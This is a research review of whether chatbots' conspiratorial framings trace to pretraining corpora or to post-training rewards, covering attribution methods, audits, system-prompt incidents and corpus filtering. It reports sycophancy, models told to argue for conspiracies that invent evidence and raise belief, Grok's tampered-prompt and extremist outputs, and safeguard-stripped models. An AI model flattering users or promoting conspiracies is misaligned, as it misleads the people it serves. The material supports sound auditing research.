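# Tracing conspiratorial framings in chatbot outputs back to pretraining data

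## What it means to trace a conspiratorial framing to its source

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text. Chatbots occasionally explain an event as a secret plot by powerful people who mean harm. One likely cause is the web pages that models learn from, which contain many such explanations. Another possible cause is later training, when developers adjust the model to favour answers that score well, often with human raters. Researchers have several ways of telling these causes apart, but no published study appears to have traced a deployed chatbot's conspiratorial answers to specific documents. Much of the evidence therefore concerns related behaviour, such as political slant or a habit of agreeing with the user.

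### Knowing a theory, endorsing it, and arguing like one

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger et al., 2026), an audit of seven chatbots, uses the most common definition of a conspiracy theory, which is an explanation of an event or practice as the scheming of powerful people who try to hide their part in it. *CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner et al., 2025), a collection of conspiracy texts labeled by style of reasoning, adds the condition that the group must act with malicious intent. Conspiratorial framing therefore means presenting an event, whatever the topic, as secretly caused by powerful, malicious people who hide the truth.

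A conspiratorial framing can be accurate. Volkswagen did conspire to cheat on emissions tests, and a chatbot that says so is correct. A count of answers that mention villains and secrets will therefore include some good answers, so careful auditors also have to examine how each answer handles evidence.

People call a chatbot conspiratorial for different reasons. It may be able to explain a theory, such as what flat-earthers believe. It may endorse the theory. Or it may argue the way conspiracy theorists do about a subject that has no conspiracy theory. To separate knowledge from endorsement, *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (Levy, Saxon and Wang, 2021), a study of the early language model GPT-2, counts "The Earth is flat" as affirming the theory, but not a sentence that calls the flat Earth a conspiracy theory. Real chatbot answers often fall in between.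 FitzGerald and colleagues treat a bare description of a theory as neutral, but they count it as a problem when an answer presents the theory as equal to the official findings. One answer did this by listing the Mafia and the CIA alongside the official inquiry into the Kennedy assassination.

A model may also reason in a conspiratorial style without endorsing particular theories. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) surveyed a range of models. Average agreement was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 3.4 for statements that nothing is a coincidence, but 2.2, which amounts to disagreement, for beliefs about UFOs. One explanation, offered in the paper as speculation, is that developers train against specific, explicit beliefs and pay less attention to the general outlook. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from writing a conspiratorial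 answer, so the result is only a hint that a model could reject the famous theories and still reason like their believers.

### A checklist and an example

For the style itself, Lewandowsky and Cook (2020), in *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook*, list seven traits under the acronym CONSPIR. Here is an invented chatbot answer to a question about why a town's swimming pool closed:

> The council says the boiler cracked. Boilers don't just crack in the same week a developer offers to buy the land. The council has wanted families off that site for years. An outside engineer has now "confirmed" the crack, which shows how far they will go to get people to believe the story. The people who point this out are protecting the town, but they get called cranks.

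| Trait | Meaning | In the pool answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictory | Accepts ideas that cannot both be true | Absent |
| Overriding suspicion | Distrusts the official account so completely that nothing outside the theory counts | The boiler explanation gets no hearing |
| Nefarious intent | Assumes that the conspirators mean harm | The council wants families gone |
| Something must be wrong | Gives up particular claims if necessary, but never the conclusion that the official account is a deception | Impossible to tell from one answer |
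| Persecuted victim | Casts believers as both victims and heroes | The "cranks" protect the town |
| Immune to evidence | Turns evidence against the theory into evidence for it | The engineer's report proves the cover-up |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Allows no accidents | The crack and the offer came in one week |

Bates and colleagues dropped "something must be wrong" as a separate label because they could rarely tell it from overriding suspicion in short texts. The remaining labels still leave room for judgement, as shown by their two trained annotators' agreement of 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The checklist was first written to describe how people think. When applied to a chatbot, it describes only the wording and can't show whether the model holds a belief.

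### How developers make a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. Next, in pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given the first lines of a forum post claiming the moon landing was faked, it will probably write more of the post.

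Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts and the answers they want. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. The reward often comes from a second model that predicts what human raters would like. For mathematics or code, it can come from checking the result.

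Two further things affect a chatbot's answers without changing the model. The developer can put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation, and the chatbot can search the web and read pages before answering. If a conspiratorial answer draws on one of those pages, its source is that page rather than the pretraining corpus, so anyone tracing answers to pretraining has to switch search off or allow for it.

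### Which texts point to a document

Levy and colleagues sort conspiracy text by its relation to the training data. Memorised text matches a passage in the data exactly. Generalised text has no exact match but follows the same ideas. Hallucinated text is false and follows none of the existing theories about its topic.

Only memorised text can be traced to a particular document, and even then several sites may carry the same passage. Generalised text may draw on thousands of pages that tell a story in different words, so no single page is the source. The pool answer would count as hallucinated because no theories about that pool exist, yet its style of argument appears on pages about many other subjects. The scheme sorts text by content and has no separate category for style. The scheme is also hard to apply. Levy and colleagues worked without GPT-2's training data, and they counted memorised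 and generalised text together when they measured how often the model produced conspiracy theories.

An exact match between an output and a training document does not show that the document helped cause the output. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support an output from sources that helped cause it. A page containing "follow the money" matches any answer that uses the phrase, but the model would very likely have learned it without that page.

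### Two accounts of where the framing comes from

According to the source account, conspiratorial framing comes from identifiable documents in the pretraining corpus. FitzGerald and colleagues make the general case using the Kennedy assassination. Six decades of books, documentaries and forum threads have linked terms like "grassy knoll" and "second shooter" to conspiratorial explanations, and a model that learns to predict such text learns those associations. On this view, post-training may discourage the conclusions but cannot fully remove the associations. The argument is inferred from how models work, since the audit tested only chatbots' responses and did not examine any corpus. It is quite convincing about content, because the lore of the assassination has to come from text somewhere. It is much less clear whether a chatbot's manner of arguing comes from any particular set of pages.

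The incentive account holds that post-training rewards select conspiratorial framing from general narrative skills. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the skills: in pretraining a model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A model that can continue thrillers and investigative journalism has had to learn about hidden motives and cover-ups, whether or not it ever saw a conspiracy site. (The characters come from documents too, so this picture does not belong to the incentive account alone.)

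Among explanations based on training rewards, the best known is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) notes that a chatbot may therefore back up a conspiracy theory the user already believes. Sycophancy does not explain why a chatbot would volunteer a plot in reply to a neutral question. An incentive account of such cases needs some other reward, perhaps raters' liking for dramatic or confident explanations, and separate evidence that this reward exists.

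### What "caused by these documents" means

Training data attribution, the study of how much particular training examples contribute to a model's behaviour, gives the word "caused" a definite meaning. Train the model again without the documents and see whether the behaviour changes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of an example as a difference between two models, and the definition extends directly to a group of documents *S* in a corpus *D*:

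influence of *S* = *m*(model trained on *D*) − *m*(model trained on *D* without *S*)

Here *m* is whatever one wants to measure. For conspiratorial framing, it could be the share of answers, to a fixed list of questions, that judges mark as conspiratorial. If the share is 6% with the documents and 2% without them, their influence is 4 percentage points.

The definition is simple but hard to apply to a chatbot. Training involves chance, in the model's starting values and in the order of the data, so two models trained on the same corpus will differ somewhat. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the spread of results over many training runs with and without the documents. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds and 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing just 50 examples, one at a time, from the training of a small version of GPT-2. Developing a leading system from scratch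 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so researchers mostly estimate the effect for large models, for instance with influence functions, which use gradients to approximate it.

Repetition makes it hard to trace a framing to a single document. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that dozens of differently worded articles may state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. A model would probably still learn the fact if any one of them were deleted, so each article has almost no influence on its own, although together they taught it. Popular conspiracy theories are at least as repetitive, so it makes sense to test a group of documents. But removing every text with a cover-up in it, including spy novels and reports on Watergate, would very likely reduce conspiratorial framing and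 show only that models learn from text. The source account is an interesting claim only if the group is fairly small, the researcher picks it by a rule stated beforehand, and removing the same amount of other text does not have the same effect.

The retraining also has to include post-training. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with learners whose behaviour shapes the data they see later, as a chatbot's does in reinforcement learning. Removing documents from pretraining changes the answers the model writes, and so changes which answers are available to reward.

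### What each account predicts

| Test | Source account | Incentive account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, neutral questions | Framing is already common, most of all on topics where the corpus is full of it | Framing is rare unless the prompt invites it, and rises during post-training |
| Model pretrained without the suspect documents, same post-training | Framing falls and stays low, on new topics as well | Details of known theories disappear, but the framing returns on new topics like the pool |
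| Same base model, different reward | Framing changes little, or goes quiet and is easy to bring back | Framing rises and falls with the reward |

The base-model test is easy to get wrong because a base model continues whatever text it receives, so a prompt in the style of a conspiracy forum will produce more text in that style. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, show one way to avoid this. They give base and chat models the same scripted exchanges as a plain transcript with "User" and "Assistant" labels, a format that both can continue.

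Studies of other traits suggest that the results for conspiratorial framing may well be mixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. The patterns of bias followed the pretrained model more than the instruction data. This supports pretraining as the source, but the experiment swapped example answers and never varied a reward, so it barely tests the incentive account.

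Huang and Cai measured sycophancy, again with no conspiracy content, at 741 points in the training of 30 open models. In most of the models, the tendency to yield to the user was present before post-training. However, the pattern of which questions a model yielded on took shape mainly during post-training. For one model, Tülu-3 8B, using its own checkpoint after preference optimisation removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions the finished model would yield on. Using a sibling model, trained from the same base by another route, removed only 19%. Conspiratorial framing could easily work the same way, with the pretraining corpus setting how readily a model suggests a hidden plot and the rewards in post-training determining which questions lead it to do so.

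The two causes may also depend on each other, in which case no one can say how much of the effect is due to each. Suppose 8% of a chatbot's answers show the framing, and either removing the documents or changing the reward alone lowers this to 1%. Both causes would pass the counterfactual test, and researchers who tested only one would attribute nearly the whole effect to it.

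## What chatbots say about conspiracy theories, and what comes from prompts and search

When someone asks an ordinary question about a famous conspiracy theory, most chatbots describe the theory and then explain what is wrong with it. Most will also argue well for the theory if told to. Any explanation of where conspiratorial framing comes from has to fit both behaviors. It also has to allow for causes outside the model, namely the system prompt and the web pages a chatbot reads before answering.

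### An early test on a base model

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a base model. Levy and colleagues tested it on 17 topics, such as the Moon landing and the Holocaust, that most crowd workers linked to a conspiracy theory. They gave GPT-2 the opening words of a sentence about each topic and had it generate 20 continuations of 50 tokens each, for a total of 340 texts per model setting. When a topic's name revealed the theory, they changed the wording, so the prompt for the flat Earth was "The Earth is". Seven crowd workers compared each text with a summary of the known theories. The researchers then checked by hand the texts that a clear majority had marked as affirming a theory.

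The largest of the three versions tested has 762 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It affirmed a conspiracy theory in nearly 10% of its texts. The medium version did so about half as often, and the smallest did so in a little over 1% of its texts. Levy and colleagues conclude that larger models memorise more. Small models also write less coherently on every topic, which may explain part of the difference.

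They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a low temperature, the model mostly chooses the tokens with the highest probability. Lowering the temperature generally produced more conspiracy theories, apart from a slight dip when GPT-2 always chose the most likely token. For topics including 9/11, UFOs and the Moon landing, GPT-2 gave conspiratorial continuations some of the highest probabilities, so the theories were not just rare accidents of sampling.

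In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-2 complete the phrase "The conspiracy theory is that" thousands of times and compared each completion with its first page of Google results. At lower temperatures, the theories that were most predictable to the model tended to overlap most with text on the web. At the default temperature, the link was much weaker. The overlap fits the source account as far as content goes, although Google results are only a stand-in for GPT-2's training data. GPT-2 is also tiny by today's standards, and the 10% applies only to topics already famous for their conspiracy theories.

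### How chatbots answer a curious user

In November 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues asked six chatbots scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories, posing as someone who had heard a rumour and wanted to know more. They tested Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in both its normal mode and a joking "Fun Mode", which made seven systems in total. Five of the theories were old, such as the idea that aircraft trails contain secretly sprayed chemicals. The other four concerned recent news, including a claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. Some questions were neutral, while others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

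All the systems tended to describe the theory and label it a conspiracy theory, and most of them usually countered it with facts. Google's Gemini often declined to answer, giving stock replies to 36 of the questions. Grok was more likely than the others to present the theory and the official account as two sides of a debate, especially in Fun Mode.

The chatbots handled the Kennedy assassination differently from the other topics. Every chatbot described the theories at length, and the answers mostly avoided a firm position and encouraged further investigation. FitzGerald and colleagues note that real questions about the case remain open. They also suspect that companies build safeguards topic by topic, with the most care for racism and for national traumas such as 9/11. The chatbots regularly expressed disapproval of questions that blamed Israel for 9/11, and even Fun Mode did not treat that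 theory as one side of a debate.

Someone who favours the source account would instead cite sixty years of books about Kennedy. An audit of answers can't separate these explanations, because a topic may have both a large conspiratorial literature and weak safeguards. But the chatbots firmly countered 9/11 conspiracy theories, which also have an enormous literature. The amount of conspiratorial text on the web is therefore, by itself, a poor predictor of what a finished chatbot will say.

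The slant of the question made little difference. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. Each test was a single question, though, so a believer who keeps pushing might get different answers. The companies have also updated their chatbots many times since.

### Connecting events that may be unrelated

*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* surveyed four open models (ones anyone can download), which agreed with some general conspiratorial statements but not with beliefs about UFOs. UFOs were the only specific theory in the survey, so that contrast rests on a single case. Some of the general statements are also quite reasonable, such as the claim that the public never hears about many very important things. People in an earlier study agreed with that statement slightly more than the models did (4.1 against 3.9 on a five-point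 scale).

The models stood out on a different statement, that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities. They averaged 3.8, compared with 2.9 for people. One of the four models was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed, and it agreed more strongly with the conspiratorial statements. This suggests that safeguards reduce such agreement, although one altered model is weak evidence.

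Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar tendency in everyday stories. In one, an office administrator notices a jump in emails between the boss and a coworker, then misses out on a promotion the next day. In another, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices sharply. The models rated how connected the events were on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning uncertain. People averaged 4.34 and nine chat models averaged 5.37. The models' averages ranged from 4.14 for a small DeepSeek model to 6.46 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

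The ratings changed with the evidence in the stories, so the high ones did not just reflect a tendency to pick high numbers. When four models rated altered versions of the stories, their ratings fell to about 2.6 if the order of events counted against a connection and rose above 6.6 if the story included direct evidence for one. The researchers also wrote eight more scenarios, on subjects such as a scholarship, a lease and a restaurant inspection. The same four models averaged between 4.5 and 6.2 across all ten scenarios, but no people rated the new ones.

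How much of this is error is debatable. Three competitors who meet and then all raise their prices look a lot like a price-fixing ring, so a rating of 6 for that story seems defensible. The gap between the models' ratings and people's ratings is better evidence of error than the models' distance from 4. A high rating also falls well short of conspiratorial framing, since it need not imply malice or a cover-up.

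Still, a readiness to connect events is part of the framing, and here it appeared in stories that no well-known conspiracy theory covers. This fits the incentive account, but the source account could also explain it if models learned the habit from conspiratorial pages on other topics. Mai and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the habit.

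The researchers did examine the internal activity of three of the open models, using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. These are automatically found directions in a model's activity that often match a recognisable concept. The researchers sorted the features into categories, such as analytical language and story details, and compared their activity with and without a reminder to consider other explanations and admit uncertainty. With the reminder, ratings fell by 17% to 26%, the analytical features became more active, and the story-detail features became less active.

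Next they left out the reminder and pushed the ten features it had changed most in the same direction as the reminder had. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this lowered the average rating from 5.94 to 4.48, while pushing ten random features lowered it only to 5.31. The chosen features therefore seem to affect how readily the model connects events, but the experiment doesn't link them to particular training documents.

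### Skill and inclination

A model may be able to write conspiratorial text without being inclined to. Bates and colleagues asked six models to make short texts "sound more journalistic". Fifty of the texts were excerpts from conspiracy articles, and fifty were false claims on similar topics that fact-checkers had refuted. The models simply did as asked for 40.3% of the conspiracy excerpts but only 19.7% of the refuted claims. DeepSeek-R1 refused 2% of the excerpts and 48% of the claims, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 44% of the excerpts and 48% of the claims.

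The excerpts were at least 80 words long and the claims were single sentences, so length may explain some of the difference. Models may also have seen the refuted claims and their refutations in training. Bates and colleagues then gave GPT-4o their full collection of 1,974 excerpts, and it refused about 10%. Of the CONSPIR traits, only nefarious intent and immunity to evidence made refusal more likely. In all these tests the user supplied the conspiratorial framing for the model to polish, so the results provide some evidence about safeguards but very little about what a model would write on its own.

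Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured the skill more directly, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot whose instructions were to argue either for it or against it. Standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it had that instruction. It raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against (12.9 points). A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away did no better by a statistically significant margin. (Afterwards a chatbot corrected the false claims, and belief fell below where it had started.)

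The last experiment compared four newer models. The instructions gave all of them permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Average change in belief, in points | Share of its claims that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
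| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. It probably has the skill to promote the theory, since its predecessor GPT-4o had plenty and a model has to know a theory fairly well to talk someone out of it. Costello and colleagues could only observe the model's behaviour, but the likeliest explanation is that OpenAI changed something in post-training or in other safeguards. If so, developers can largely suppress the promotion of conspiracy theories without removing the knowledge behind it. That would not show that post-training *causes* conspiratorial framing when nobody has asked for it.

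The same model, GPT-5.2, did much worse on the everyday stories in the test by Mai and colleagues, where its average rating of 6.24 was the second highest of the nine models. It would rarely argue for a conspiracy theory, but it readily linked a coworker's emails to a lost promotion. The tasks are very different, but the two results together fit the speculation in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* that developers mostly train against specific beliefs.

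Costello and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average gain in belief fell to 4.6 points, partly because GPT-4o ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. But it remained somewhat persuasive, because it could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. This makes it harder to trace a conspiratorial answer to its source. If every sentence in the answer is true, a search for matching documents may lead to newspapers and official reports, while the conspiratorial part is in how the model combined the facts.

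### When the system prompt is the cause

In the Puppeteers survey, the researchers also put a list of conspiracy beliefs into the system prompt. Average agreement with the conspiratorial statements rose above 4.5 out of 5, while answers to unrelated control questions barely changed. The Puppeteers survey describes this as ordinary instruction-following, but it shows that a list of beliefs in the prompt is enough to make a model agree with conspiracy claims. Someone who saw only the answers could easily conclude that the model had absorbed a conspiratorial outlook from its training data.

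Grok's Fun Mode probably worked in a similar way. xAI removed the button for it in December 2024, but users could still turn it on by typing a request, so it most likely used different instructions rather than a separately trained model. When FitzGerald and colleagues asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Fun Mode's answer included a joke about smoke and fire and the conclusion that the truth "remains elusive".

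In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt of Grok's account on X without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, xAI blamed a software update that had restored old instructions and made Grok prone to echo extremist posts.

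A company has an interest in blaming an instruction instead of its model. The explanation is still convincing for May, because an inserted instruction would make a fixed topic keep turning up in unrelated conversations, and pretraining data would be unlikely to have that effect overnight. The July case is less clear. An instruction to be blunt and match the tone of other posts contains nothing about Jews, so the content had to come from somewhere else, either the posts Grok was reading or its training.

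Prompts can also include explicit instructions to use conspiratorial framings. In August 2025, the system prompt for an optional Grok persona became public. It instructed the model to play a "crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on the forum 4chan. xAI chose this role, but the model had to have learned from its training how such a person talks.

### Web search and the Pravda dispute

Most evidence on search concerns Russian propaganda, only some of which is conspiratorial. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard suspected "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with false stories to get them into chatbots' training data or search results.

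Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from both Britain and Switzerland, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each place. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini. A larger share, 8%, cited a Pravda site, but most of these answers cast doubt on the claim. Among the answers that cited a Pravda site without using it as support, about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

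The two percentages measure different things. Of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues used, only five came from NewsGuard. Three others concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and coding rules, for using questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. If the last criticism is right, 33% overestimates how often chatbots endorsed the claims. But 5% is not a general rate either, since it depends on the mix of hand-picked questions.

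Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are queries for which few reliable pages exist, so poor sources dominate the search results. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to the NewsGuard questions or the questions based on obscure stories, and none were responses to questions about widely debunked claims. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

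This argument is weaker than it looks, because a deliberate campaign could produce the same pattern. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would have the most success on obscure topics, where there is little competition. Alyukov and colleagues note that people can create data voids on purpose. Their results are better evidence about *how* the pages reached the answers than about whether anyone planned it. The study also provides little evidence about pretraining, because the chatbots could search the web. A cited Pravda page most likely came from a search, and a false claim without a citation could have come from either search or pretraining.

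*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports encouraging results from a more recent test, which the US public radio network NPR ran with NewsGuard in the summer of 2026 using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and they repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Perhaps those summaries stay closer to the pages the search finds, but comparing finished products can't confirm that.

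### Checks before blaming the training data

Before treating a conspiratorial answer as evidence about training, a researcher needs to rule out these outside causes.

- Turn web search off. If the product doesn't allow that, save the pages the chatbot read and check whether the framing is already in them.
- Know the system prompt. Companies add their own instructions to their apps and can change them overnight, so it is much safer to run an open model, where the researcher controls the whole prompt.
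- Ask neutrally, in a new conversation. "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" already contains the accusation, and "Who killed JFK?" does not. The small effect of leading questions in 2024 is no guarantee for other models, or for long conversations in which the user keeps returning to a theory.
- Ask many times. When Alyukov and colleagues compared copies of the same chatbot, the copies disagreed on whether to support a false claim in 3–4% of cases for most chatbots, but in 17% for Gemini. Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model uses conspiratorial framing in 5% of its answers to a question, ten tries will miss it completely about 60% of the time, and sixty tries about 5% of the time. The temperature and the exact model version should stay fixed throughout, since a change in either can change the rate.

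## What the training corpora contain and how outputs are matched to them

Once a researcher turns off web search and controls the system prompt, any conspiratorial framing that remains comes from the model itself. Tracing that framing to pretraining requires some knowledge of the training text. Corpora are too large to read in full, so researchers either count suspicious pages in bulk or search the corpus for the wording of a particular answer.

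### From a web page to a training corpus

Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2008 and releases a new crawl of roughly two billion pages about once a month. Its crawler, CCBot, downloads the raw code of each page. Most of that code is useless for training, so corpus builders put it through a series of filters. FineWeb, a large English corpus from the company Hugging Face, is a typical example. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a newer corpus that starts from FineWeb, lists its main steps:

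1. Drop every address on a blocklist of adult sites.
2. Extract the text of each page from the code.
3. Keep the pages that a language classifier scores at 0.65 or higher for English.
4. Apply rules that remove very repetitive pages and other obvious junk.
5. Remove near-duplicates within each crawl with MinHash, a method that compares short fingerprints of pages instead of their full text.
6. Apply more rules, mostly from an older corpus called C4.

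*FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of pages pass the language filter. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that quality filtering removed 24% of the English pages in a similar corpus. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

Small choices in how text is extracted from web pages can determine whether a conspiracy theory enters a corpus. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, used an extraction program set to leave out readers' comments. That setting would remove a theory posted in the comments under a news article but keep the article. The choice of program can also affect models' benchmark scores. In tests for *DataComp-LM* (2024), two extraction programs each raised scores by at least 2.5 points over the plain text that Common Crawl supplies.

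Corpora also differ in how duplicates were removed. Removing exact copies across all crawls cut the German collection from 786 million documents to 111 million. FineWeb's builders compared pages only within each crawl, so an article that stays online for years can appear in the corpus many times. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so a long-lived conspiracy page is more likely to be memorised than one that vanished after a month.

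Standard filters do not check whether a page is true. The rules for *Olmo 3* (2025), a recent model with an open corpus, delete lines that contain too many digits or phrases like "items in cart". *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested such filters on pages from a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. A reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of the archived maze pages. The researchers then searched two crawls' worth of the released FineWeb and found one such page, which the language filter had scored 0.985 for English. Since some gibberish passes these filters, a fluent article about a secret world government should pass them easily.

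FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Its builders had a language model rate pages, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to select 1.3 trillion tokens. This probably removes a lot of conspiratorial ranting, although a long pseudo-scholarly essay with footnotes might still score well.

### Early audits

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, which Google made from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Filtering cut 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 156 billion. Google's patent site supplied the most text, and Wikipedia and several large newspapers were also among the largest sources.

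Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 shows how crude a filter can be, though it did not count conspiracy sites. C4 excludes every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. When the audit grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Such a filter misses a conspiracy theory that uses none of the listed words, and it could easily delete a debunking article that quotes an obscene forum post.

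The audit also compared ethnic stereotypes in the corpus with those in a model's behaviour. A question-answering model trained on C4 favoured "Jewish" over "Arab" when choosing whom to associate with good or bad traits. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues point out that this does not establish a causal link. Someone could make the same comparison for conspiratorial framing, topic by topic, but it would not establish a causal link either.

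In 2023 the *Washington Post* examined C4 site by site with the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory. According to the journalism site Storybench, the reporters' first set of sites held only 8% of the tokens, so the institute gave them all 15.7 million domains. The reporters sorted the domains using categories from a web analytics firm. Gizmodo reported that C4 included the Russian state broadcaster RT, the far-right news site Breitbart, the forum 4chan and smaller sites that promote conspiracy theories.

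A site can appear in a corpus and contribute very little text to it. The harassment forum Kiwi Farms made up 0.00004% of C4's tokens, or around 60,000, about the length of a short novel.

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, sampled Common Crawl before the usual quality filtering. They ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages, 1% of the files in a crawl from late 2020. The detectors flagged between 4% and 6.4% of pages, but they often flagged different ones. One detector also picked up racially charged conspiracy theories, which the researchers did not count separately.

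They then tested a common quality filter, which ranks pages by how predictable they are to a small language model trained on good text such as Wikipedia. Pages with ten or more sexual terms were far rarer in the best third (0.08%) than in the worst (1.98%). Hate speech was about equally common in both, with one detector flagging 5.77% of the best third and 5.66% of the worst. The result concerns hate speech rather than conspiracy theories, but it supports the suspicion that a filter for good prose lets hostile ideas through if the sentences are well formed.

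Luccioni and Viviano cite earlier work as finding more than 300,000 documents from unreliable news sites and banned Reddit pages in Common Crawl, but according to Dodge and colleagues, that work studied a different corpus, OpenWebText. The number is therefore not a reliable estimate for Common Crawl.

### Propaganda networks in Common Crawl

For *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl for known Russian and Chinese influence operations. These included the Pravda network, the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, and Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media stories through their own websites. The researchers also gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article to see whether the model would write the rest.

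| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama's completions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | No fair test possible, since most pages are newer than the model |
| One RT article about biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages | No match |
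| Glassbridge news pages | Empty shells in every page checked | No match |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | One almost word for word, plus companies' phone numbers and addresses |

The Glassbridge shells are an accident of web design. Those pages load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run.

The RT article is the most relevant result here, because the Kremlin's laboratory story is close to a conspiracy theory in the usual sense. A base model reproduced the article nearly verbatim, so it almost certainly trained on a copy, though that copy may have come from another site that reposted the article. The prompt was the article's first sentence, a cue that someone asking a chatbot a neutral question about Ukrainian laboratories would not give. DFRLab did not test whether the article affects answers to ordinary questions.

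The failure with Reliable Russian News is also ambiguous. DFRLab takes it as a sign that pages in Common Crawl do not always end up in a model's training data, which is plausible given how much filtering developers do. But models can recite only a small part of their training data, so Llama might have trained on thousands of pages from Reliable Russian News and still been unable to repeat any of them.

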